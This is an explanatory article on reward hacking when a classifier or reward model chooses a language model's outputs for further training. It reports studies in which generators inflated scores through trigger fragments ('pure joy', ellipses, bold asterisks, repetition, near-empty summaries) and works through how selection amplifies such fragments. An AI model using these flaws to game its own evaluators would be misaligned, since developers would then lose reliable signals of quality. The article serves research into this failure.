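# Reward hacking by short text fragments when a classifier selects a model's outputs, and the loss of output diversity

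## How a classifier is used to choose training data from a model's own outputs

Developers often train a language model on its own outputs. They sample many outputs, score each one with a classifier (a model that scores text for a property such as being positive, offensive or correct), and train the model further on those that score well. The method is inexpensive and often works, but it depends on how well the score measures the property. If a few words are enough to raise the score, outputs containing those words fill the training data, the model learns to repeat them, and its outputs become more alike. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring rather than through the quality the score is meant to measure.

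The procedure is called rejection sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), among other names. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented ways of training a model on preferences, and says there is no standard explanation of why it works so well.

### Tokens, sampling and scores

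A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the output ends. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is therefore a product over its T tokens:

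p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The model draws each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can give many different outputs for a classifier to choose from. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Values below 1 shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model that writes short film reviews and wants it to write positive ones. After the words "the last half hour is pure", the model might give "joy" a probability of 0.2 and "chaos" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. "Pure joy" is a fragment, which is a token or short run of tokens, from a punctuation mark to a brief phrase. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words, so "pure joy" is also a 2-gram. Counting words, the sentence "It was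 pure joy" contains three 2-grams and two 3-grams.

To find the positive reviews, the developer needs a classifier. One common kind learns from texts that people have labelled, in this case reviews marked positive or negative, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that developers read as the probability of the label "positive". Another kind, usually called a reward model, learns from comparisons. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe one that Meta built for its social chatbots. Annotators saw alternative replies to the same conversation and ranked them by how engaging they were. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

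−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where r is the score, y_c the chosen reply, y_r the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises above the other's. Nothing in the formula records why the annotator preferred that reply, so any feature that tends to go with preferred replies can raise the score. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the classifier with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, and returns 1 or 0.

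### From samples to a training set

Lambert lays the procedure out as a grid, with a row for each prompt and a column for each sampled output. The classifier fills the grid with scores. In his worked example there are five prompts with four outputs each:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
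| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Selection means keeping only the outputs that pass a score threshold or rank highest. Best-of-n, which samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, takes one output from each row: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the top quarter of the whole grid also yields five outputs, but a different five. Prompt 3 now supplies two of them and prompt 5 none. A threshold of 0.75 leaves only three outputs, from prompts 2, 3 and 4. So the choice of rule already affects variety, before any training: a rule that compares scores across prompts can drop some prompts altogether. (Lambert himself keeps the name best-of-n for picking an answer to show a user, with no training afterwards. The picking is the same.)

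The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the model further by adjusting its parameters θ to make the kept outputs more probable. It maximises the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over the kept set. In the basic version, every kept output counts equally whatever its score, so a review that passed because of a flaw in the classifier has the same weight as one that passed on its merits.

The developer can stop there or repeat the process with samples from the new model. Methods differ in which model each new round of training starts from. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, returns to the same base model each time and adds the new data to the old, to avoid drift. Other methods continue from the latest model, so each round starts with what the model learned in the previous one.

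### ReST, an early worked-out version

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, clearly defined the loop and tested it on machine translation. In the "Grow" step, one of the method's two parts, the current model translates each source sentence many times, at a temperature of 0.8 and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model generated 100 candidates per sentence for a German–English dataset, 25 for a much larger Chinese–English one and 1,000 for an internal English–Chinese one. A learned reward model, Metric X, then scores every candidate without using a human translation.

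In the "Improve" step, the developers discard every sample that scores below a threshold and fine-tune on the rest, together with the original human translations that also pass. Sampling takes the most compute, so they reuse one batch of samples for several Improve steps, raising the threshold each time through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each increase leaves a smaller set with a higher average score from the reward model. After the last Improve step, the model can supply the samples for another Grow step. A single threshold can leave difficult sentences with no training data, so Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping a top percentage of samples for each sentence, with about the same results.

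On German–English translation, ordinary supervised training gave an average reward model score of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step with four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Human raters also preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions in a different order than the reward model did. Their ratings were best after one Grow step, although the reward model's score kept rising after that. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it learned from.

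They had also tested the reward model by hand on altered translations, and found that repeating a sentence occasionally raised a translation's score, however good or bad it was to begin with. This flaw in the reward model does not show that the trained translators learned to repeat themselves, but selection can amplify the effect of this kind of flaw.

### Where such loops are in use

Some systems in 2025 and 2026 select outputs with a learned score, much as ReST did. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a system that suggests queries to users of a conversational product. The model writes 50 candidates, a reward model ranks them, and the top three distinct ones become training data. At Meta, Nie and colleagues generated several replies to each prompt from real traffic and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold. They rebuilt this training set with each model update,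 over 15 versions of the chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

Much other current work is on agents and reasoning, where a program can do the checking. *WHALE* (2026) trains a model only on those of its own runs that a verifier accepted, then samples again. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four reasoning attempts per question and puts a selection stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. *Marathoner* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 40,820 runs that had passed every unit test, but those runs came from a larger model rather than the small model itself. A stray phrase is unlikely to make a broken program pass its tests, so the danger from fragments is greatest where another model reads the text and scores it.

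### Reinforcement learning against the same score

Reinforcement learning does without the kept set. The developer samples outputs, scores them, and updates the model on the scores directly: the size and direction of each adjustment depend on the score, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and, in most versions, low-scoring ones less so. Then the updated model produces fresh samples. Developers often add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. With p₀ for the starting model and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

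average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

where the KL term is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of log p_θ(y | x) − log p₀(y | x). Lambert reports that most systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback use some such term as of 2026.

Much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, so it matters how far the two methods are alike. One way to see it is to write down the distribution of outputs that each method steers towards. For selection with a threshold τ, leaving aside any human-written data in the mix, Gulcehre and colleagues give the starting model with the failing outputs cut away. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Lambert derives the starting model reweighted by an exponential of the score:

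selection: p₀(y | x) × [1 if r(x, y) > τ, otherwise 0] ÷ Z

reinforcement learning: p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z′

Z and Z′ make the probabilities add up to 1. In both formulas, the new factor depends on the output only through its score, so a flaw in r affects both. Two reviews of the same film with the same score get the same boost, even if one is good and the other is nonsense containing a phrase that happens to raise its score.

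*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that when the score is 0 or 1, fine-tuning on the accepted outputs maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The proof uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio of the new model's probability of an output to the old model's. The two sides are equal at u = 1, so the bound is tight while the new model is close to the old one and loosens as they diverge.

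The methods can perform similarly in practice as well. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. Plain selection and fine-tuning raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, compared with 52.5% for PPO and 56.3% for GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. A refined version of the selection method reached 56.1%, but it lost entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, much faster than GRPO. The checker was hard to fool, so the loss of entropy can be explained without a flaw in the score. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to training only on accepted outputs.

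A single round of selection can only choose among outputs the starting model has produced, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes and can exploit a flaw in the reward further. In translation experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues, PPO lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left it unchanged. They thought the drop might be a sign of reward hacking.

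The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot also failed at the reinforcement-learning stage. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply, though Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the reward model in general, not to emoji in particular. Reinforcement-learning experiments are therefore good evidence about which flaws a score has, but weaker evidence about how quickly those flaws would show up under selection.

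### The failure, and the example of "pure joy"

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking using two quantities. The first, r*, is how well an output meets the developers' aims, and the second, r̃, is the score they use in its place. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r*. The definition covers human-preference models, AI judges and checking programs, since each reduces a complicated aim to a simple score.

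A trigger fragment is a short run of words that raises the classifier's score whether or not the text has the wanted property. Outputs that contain the fragment are more likely to pass selection, so they make up a larger share of the training data than of the original samples. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the fragment more often. This can lead to diversity collapse, a large fall in the variety of the model's outputs, within one prompt or across prompts.

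In the film-review example, the trigger fragment is "pure joy". The phrase nearly always came with praise in the labelled reviews the classifier learned from, so the classifier accepts even sarcastic reviews that contain it, such as "Pure joy, if your idea of fun is two hours in a stalled lift." A favourable review in plainer words ("quietly well made, and the ending works") may well fall short of the threshold. The pass rate, which is the share of a given kind of output that the classifier accepts, is close to 100% for reviews with "pure joy" and a good deal lower for reviews without it. Before selection, the generator uses the phrase only occasionally, sometimes in praise and sometimes in mockery.

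## Why a few words can be enough to raise a classifier's score

The classifier in the film-review example should give "pure joy" some weight, but not in a sarcastic review. Defining exactly which fragments are triggers therefore requires deciding which evidence a classifier should use, and researchers disagree about this.

### Triggers and legitimate cues

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious, because no single word should carry any information about the label. For example, a film review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive, but they attribute this to how people happen to write reviews. A competent reader knows that negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the word's meaning, and never judges a review by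 that word alone.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together very different correlations. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment as it was, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The test is whether the true label changes when one word is changed and the rest is kept. Someone who knows the subject has to judge this, because labelled data alone show only which words and labels occur together.

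For choosing training data, Eisenstein's line is the more useful one. A sentiment classifier that ignored "amazing" would simply be a worse classifier. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the idea measurable with two probabilities:

- necessity: in a text that has the word and the label, the chance that the label changes when another fitting word replaces it
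- sufficiency: in a text that has neither, the chance that putting the word in produces the label

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for the review's sentiment, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency, because a reader needs it to work out the sentiment but cannot do so from that word alone. "The movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency, since adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive.

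These probabilities describe the true label, whereas a trigger fragment depends on a gap between the truth and the score. Let y be a text, y + f the same text with fragment f worked into it, and r the classifier's score. Then

gain(f) = average of r(y + f) − r(y), over texts where neither y nor y + f has the wanted property

A fragment f is a trigger fragment for a classifier if the gain from adding it is clearly above zero. When the classifier only accepts or rejects, the gain is the rise in the pass rate among texts that should fail. For example, suppose a classifier accepts 6 of 200 hostile reviews. If a writer adds a sarcastic "pure joy" to each review, leaving them all hostile, and the classifier then accepts 120, the gain is (120 − 6) ÷ 200, or 0.57.

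Some fragments are cues in some texts and triggers in others. Adding "excellent" to a lukewarm review often makes it positive, and the average excludes such cases because the true label has changed. It still includes texts whose true label stays the same, such as "an excellent cure for insomnia" or "the popcorn was excellent, which is more than I can say for the film". "Excellent" is a trigger to the extent that it raises the scores of these texts too, even if it is a good cue elsewhere.

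An insult can raise a classifier's score in much the same way. Suppose a developer wants offensive sentences to test a safety filter. The insult makes "you are an idiot" offensive, so a classifier should respond to it there, but the same word may be no evidence of offensiveness in a sentence that reports the insult to condemn it. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, ran two hate-speech classifiers on examples of in-group usage. Both rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic, and sometimes rated other slang just as high, including a word that its users mean as high praise. Even a word that isn't rude can have this effect. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) found classifiers for which the word "Muslims" was enough to get a neutral text labeled as hate speech. A developer using such a classifier would collect neutral sentences about Muslims when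 selecting for offensive text and discard them when selecting against it.

A near-empty summary can pass a classifier without containing a trigger fragment as defined above. If the classifier checks only whether a summary follows from the article, a two-word summary may be faithful and pass, since it contains nothing false. This is still reward hacking, because the developers do not get what they wanted, but a more accurate faithfulness classifier would not help. They would also have to score something else, such as how much of the article the summary covers.

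### Mislabelled examples

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives three causes of such gaps between score and truth: annotators mislabel a whole group of texts, an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with good labels, or the generator writes texts unlike any in the classifier's training data. The experiments are dated. They used small, specialised models (one classifier had four layers) and trained the generators by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so they did not test selection with fine-tuning. They are still useful because several used Sudoku, where a simple rule shows whether the classifier is right.

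A completed Sudoku grid, read row by row, is a string of 81 digits. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to supply the rest so that no row, column or 3 × 3 block repeated a digit. Its reward was a learned classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid.

To imitate careless annotation, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, and planted 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) among those labelled valid. Every planted grid ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they sampled as a check. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, and the share of outputs ending in 7 settled at around 85%. The share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout training.

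A second generator, trained directly to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the 500 planted ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The planted grids therefore did little damage when a model copied them in proportion to their number, but a great deal once a classifier had learned a rule from them and training pushed outputs towards that rule. The rule was unusually easy to learn because the classifier never saw a correctly labelled invalid grid ending in 7, and real annotation errors are rarely so consistent.

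Still, something similar happens with larger models and messier data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 71,600 comparisons, after removing examples that contained the formatting under study. They then added a few comparisons in which the preferred reply had bold text and the rejected one did not. They tested the models on 200 pairs of replies that were identical except for the formatting, which is close to the ideal intervention. An unbiased reward model would score the formatted version higher about half the time. With bold text, this happened in 57.5% of pairs when no comparisons were added, 61% when the added comparisons made up 0.14% of the data, and 88% when they made up 0.7%, or roughly 500 comparisons. For lists, 0.7% raised the rate from 51% to 77.5%.

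### Correlations that nobody put there

A fragment can also raise the score when all the training labels are correct. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, chosen at random and correctly labelled. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, some digit repeated among the last nine numbers. Checking for such a repeat was therefore almost as accurate as checking the whole grid, and the classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out data. Over the first 1,500 training steps, the generator produced about 133,000 grids without such a repeat. Their average reward was above 0.98, although 92.8% of them were invalid.

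In the translation experiment, which is closer to ordinary writing, expert annotators had marked the worst errors in a set of Chinese–English translations, and the classifier learned to predict for each token whether it lay outside any marked error. The annotators had left "..." unmarked in 98.3% of its occurrences, since an ellipsis is seldom the worst error in a sentence. The classifier then gave "..." a reward close to 1 almost wherever it appeared. As reinforcement learning went on, the ellipsis spread to more than three quarters of sampled translations. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never rose above 21.0 in any run.

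Different fragments took over in other runs. One was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the annotated tokens and had no marked errors about 95% of the time. Where a sentence should have said that 66 countries had reported evidence of the Zika virus, the model wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In another run, the fragment was "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular tokens would only lead the model to use others, perhaps ones that are harder to notice. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the fragments changing from run to run.

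Preference data for chatbots contain milder correlations of the same sort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared the choices of four reward models trained on the collection with those of human raters. The models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases for jargon, but in only about 15% for list structure, because the raters liked lists too. List formatting is thus partly a legitimate cue to what people prefer, while jargon looks much more like a trigger.

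### Texts the classifier has never seen

The remaining cause in Pang and colleagues' account is a gap in the labelled data. They trained a classifier only on grids ending in 1. It misclassified 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. The training data hadn't determined how it should treat those other grids, and its errors happened to raise the generator's reward. Rewards again rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

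The near-empty summaries came from a similar gap in the classifier's labelled data. Pang and colleagues trained a model to summarise clusters of news articles. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to the articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data was seven tokens long, so the classifier had no examples showing whether a two-token summary was acceptable. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the model's summaries were two tokens or fewer. The researchers concede that such summaries can technically follow from the articles, so it is hard to say how many of the high scores were errors.

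BLEURT, a learned translation metric, did not penalize repetition. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data had more than 40% of their 3-grams repeated, and long translations were also rare. Pang and colleagues examined a translation model's output for the longest source sentences during the model's training. Translations with that much repetition averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, against 42.3 for those with little, and the translations of these long sentences grew more repetitive as training raised the score.

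Repetition spread in this experiment although its advantage was tiny, and the results do not establish that the reward caused the spread. Language models often repeat themselves in long outputs anyway, and a fault can persist if the score does not penalise it, even when the score does not favour it.

### Why high test accuracy gives no protection

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled texts set aside before training. The classifiers in Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiments all scored between 96.5% and 99.9% accuracy on this test. But accuracy is an average over the test set, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier judges the different texts a generator produces during training.

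Let B be a group of texts that the classifier always gets wrong, such as invalid grids ending in 7. If B makes up a share b of the test set, these errors lower the classifier's test accuracy by only b. If B makes up a share q of the generator's outputs, the classifier's error rate on the generator's outputs is at least q. In the experiment with planted mistakes, b was about 0.0005, while q rose to around 0.85 with no change to the classifier. Selection raises q whenever the generator's outputs in B pass the classifier more often than its other outputs.

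The planted mistakes did not lower the measured accuracy by as much as 0.05 percentage points. The held-out grids came from the same mislabelled data, so accepting an invalid grid that ended in 7 counted as a correct answer. When the correlation was natural, the test set shared it and contained almost no invalid grids without a repeat. Gaps in the data were also present in the test set.

Collecting more labels in the same way does not help either. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased data collection. Suppose that a word, in truth, appears equally often with positive and negative labels, but whoever gathers the data discards a negative example containing it with probability d. For every positive example that stays, 1 − d negative ones stay, so the share of positives among examples with the word is

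1 ÷ (2 − d)

This is one half when d = 0, two thirds when d = 0.5, and 91% when d = 0.9. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. A larger sample only makes the false correlation more stable, and a classifier that relies on that correlation does well on every test set gathered in the same way.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers can search for the flaws in a score directly, without waiting for a generator to find them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single tokens in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took ten reward models from a public ranking called RewardBench, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000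 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. Because they tried every token, the search was certain to find the single-token answer that each model scores highest.

The reward models' rankings differed more than their shared purpose would suggest. One developer had built one model on Gemma and another on Llama. The Gemma version ranked forms of "love" highest and placed "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above "hope", while the Llama version ranked "freedom" highest. The lowest-ranked items were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma version, and mostly code fragments in the Llama version. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for minority groups. In another test, on more than 7,000 things, people and ideas that internet users had ranked, five models put "unconditional love" first and one put "sports bra". The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was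 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking.

Such disagreement matters for selection because a fragment that helps an output win under one reward model may have no effect under another. Zhang and colleagues found that responses with added emojis won 97% of comparisons under one model and 15% under another.

Christian and colleagues also asked whether common English words score higher than rare ones. They repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and counted the models in which scores rose significantly with a word's frequency. Because positive words are more common in English, they then allowed for each word's emotional tone:

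| Prompt asks for | Models favouring frequent words | After allowing for emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| the greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| the worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Reward models tend to overvalue frequent words, but the evidence is uneven. When the question asks for "the best thing ever", tone accounts for most of the effect. The bias is clearer when the right answer is a negative word. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the underlying language model, which has learned to give common words a high probability, and that it may contribute to the generic style of chatbots.

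Single tokens are unusual answers, and testing every longer sequence is impossible, so Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring longer sequences by swapping one token at a time. With the same small Gemma-based model and the same question, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, while "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, the usual mark-up for bold text, scored 9.05. The asterisks add nothing to the answer, yet they raised the score by more than three times the standard deviation of that model's single-token scores. Many of the best longer strings were ungrammatical, and a generator held near its starting point by a KL penalty might never produce them, but chatbots routinely write pairs of asterisks.

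### Preferences that come from pretraining

Pang and colleagues' three causes all concern the labelled data, but a follow-up study points to a source that comes before any labels. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text in a stage called pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical preference data and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave those words.

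The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It became small with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000, and a pair that another team had trained by a different method still had a wide gap after more than 630,000. Christian and colleagues measured only a few kinds of value word, so this is not direct evidence about punctuation or stock phrases, but it does mean that cleaning the labels may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues' reward model may be a case of this, since it still slightly favoured bold text after they had removed every example containing it.

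### Biases that remain in leading reward models

Better data and larger models do not seem to have solved the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of the updated ranking, RewardBench 2, and found biases in all of them. In one test, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models significantly preferred the one without the hedge. Leaving the hedge out therefore raises the score whether or not the answer is right, so selection would favour confident wording.

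Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a bias against them. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with two versions of correct ones, one of about 170 words and one padded to about 480. An older reward model was much more likely to score the correct solution above the wrong one when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias toward long answers, penalised length and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

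The reward models also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise judged correctly, the model gave the user's answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models, though this typically explained only about 1% of the variation in score rankings.

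Some of these biases yield to a simple repair inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from every text before scoring:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h points along p. This significantly reduced the penalty on hedging, and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The same method reduced the length bias, and in some of the models a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also weakened the preference for agreeing when the user was right. A legitimate cue and a flaw shared the same direction, and the method could not take out one without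 the other.

Single words are also hard to judge in a case from a commercial system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its chatbots had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs, since an output that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too, and a goblin metaphor is arguably a fair sign of playfulness. OpenAI later found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

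## How selection multiplies a rare fragment

A phrase that appears in one of every 200 outputs can appear in about a fifth of the training examples after one round of selection. In the film-review example, suppose 0.5% of the sampled reviews contain "pure joy", and the classifier accepts 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Of 100,000 reviews, 500 contain the phrase, and 475 of these pass. Of the other 99,500, 1,990 pass. The selected set has 2,465 reviews, and 475 of them, about 19%, contain "pure joy".

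Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the fragment's share of the original outputs, a the pass rate with the fragment and b the pass rate without it. Then

share after selection = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

The top line is the chance that a sampled output contains the fragment and passes. The bottom line is the chance that it passes at all. The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the share with the fragment divided by the share without it:

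odds after selection = odds before selection × a/b

Here the odds start at 1 to 199 and a/b is 47.5, so the odds after selection are about 1 to 4.2. Only the ratio of the pass rates matters. A classifier that accepted 9.5% of the reviews with "pure joy" and 0.2% of the others would reject most reviews containing the phrase and still produce the same 19% share. If the model learns the new share, the next round starts from that share.

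Much smaller ratios can also produce a visible change. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, to 2.75 times its earlier rate. One selection with a/b = 2.75 would increase a rare word's frequency by the same factor. The increase in "goblin" came from reinforcement learning, which makes many small adjustments, so the comparison only shows the size of the effect.

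### Stricter thresholds

A developer who is unhappy with the selected outputs may raise the threshold, as ReST does at each Improve step. With a trigger fragment in the samples, this can make matters worse. Suppose the true quality of reviews follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score equals the quality, plus a bonus of 3.7 if the review contains "pure joy". The phrase is equally common in good and bad reviews and again appears in 0.5% of them. The effect of raising the threshold can then be calculated:

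| Pass rate without the phrase (b) | Pass rate with the phrase (a) | a/b | Share of selected reviews with the phrase | Average true quality of selected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10 | 5% | 1.7 |
| 2% | 95% | 47.5 | 19% | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 87% | 174 | 47% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 73% | 729 | 79% | 1.1 |

Raising the threshold from the second row's value to the last row's removes 95% of the plain reviews that had passed, but only 23% of those with the phrase. Few plain reviews are good enough to pass the higher threshold, while the bonus puts most reviews with the phrase well above it. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the passing reviews improves at first, then falls because reviews with the phrase crowd out the good ones.

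How selection changes a fragment's frequency depends on how the fragment affects the score. If "pure joy" raised every review containing it to 0.9 and no higher, a threshold of 0.95 would remove all of those reviews.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error and examines the average quality of accepted outputs as the threshold rises indefinitely. If the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality falls back to that of the unselected outputs. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

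A fixed bonus behaves like a light-tailed error, because every accepted review must have a true quality of at least the threshold minus 3.7. Average quality therefore recovers eventually as the threshold rises. When the threshold is so high that only one plain review in a million passes, the average is back up to 1.6, but 99.9% of the selected reviews contain "pure joy". Average quality can look respectable even when nearly every selected text has the same phrase.

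When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. With sarcasm, for example, the error depends on the kind of review, since "pure joy" misleads the classifier only when the review is hostile.

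There is also some direct evidence that stricter filtering can make models worse. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used a simple classifier to filter web pages and trained GPT-like models on equal amounts of the remaining text. As filtering became stricter, performance on later tasks improved up to a point and then declined. The study attributes the decline to the gap between what the classifier measured and the quality of the text. It did not test filtering of model outputs or trace the decline to particular fragments.

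### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no threshold, but a larger n has a similar effect. Suppose outputs with the fragment always score highest. One of them then wins whenever at least one turns up among the n samples, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5%, this is 2% for n = 4, 8% for n = 16 and 39% for n = 100. It passes 50% at n = 139.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general formula. Best-of-n returns a particular output y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The same reasoning applies to a group of outputs with neighbouring scores. If the outputs containing the fragment score above all others, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, which gives the formula above.

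However, drawing more samples eventually solves the problem if some plain reviews outscore every review with the phrase. Suppose 2% of all outputs are such plain reviews. A review with the phrase is then selected with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.975ⁿ, which peaks at about 8% near n = 44, drops to 5% at n = 100, and is practically zero at n = 1,000.

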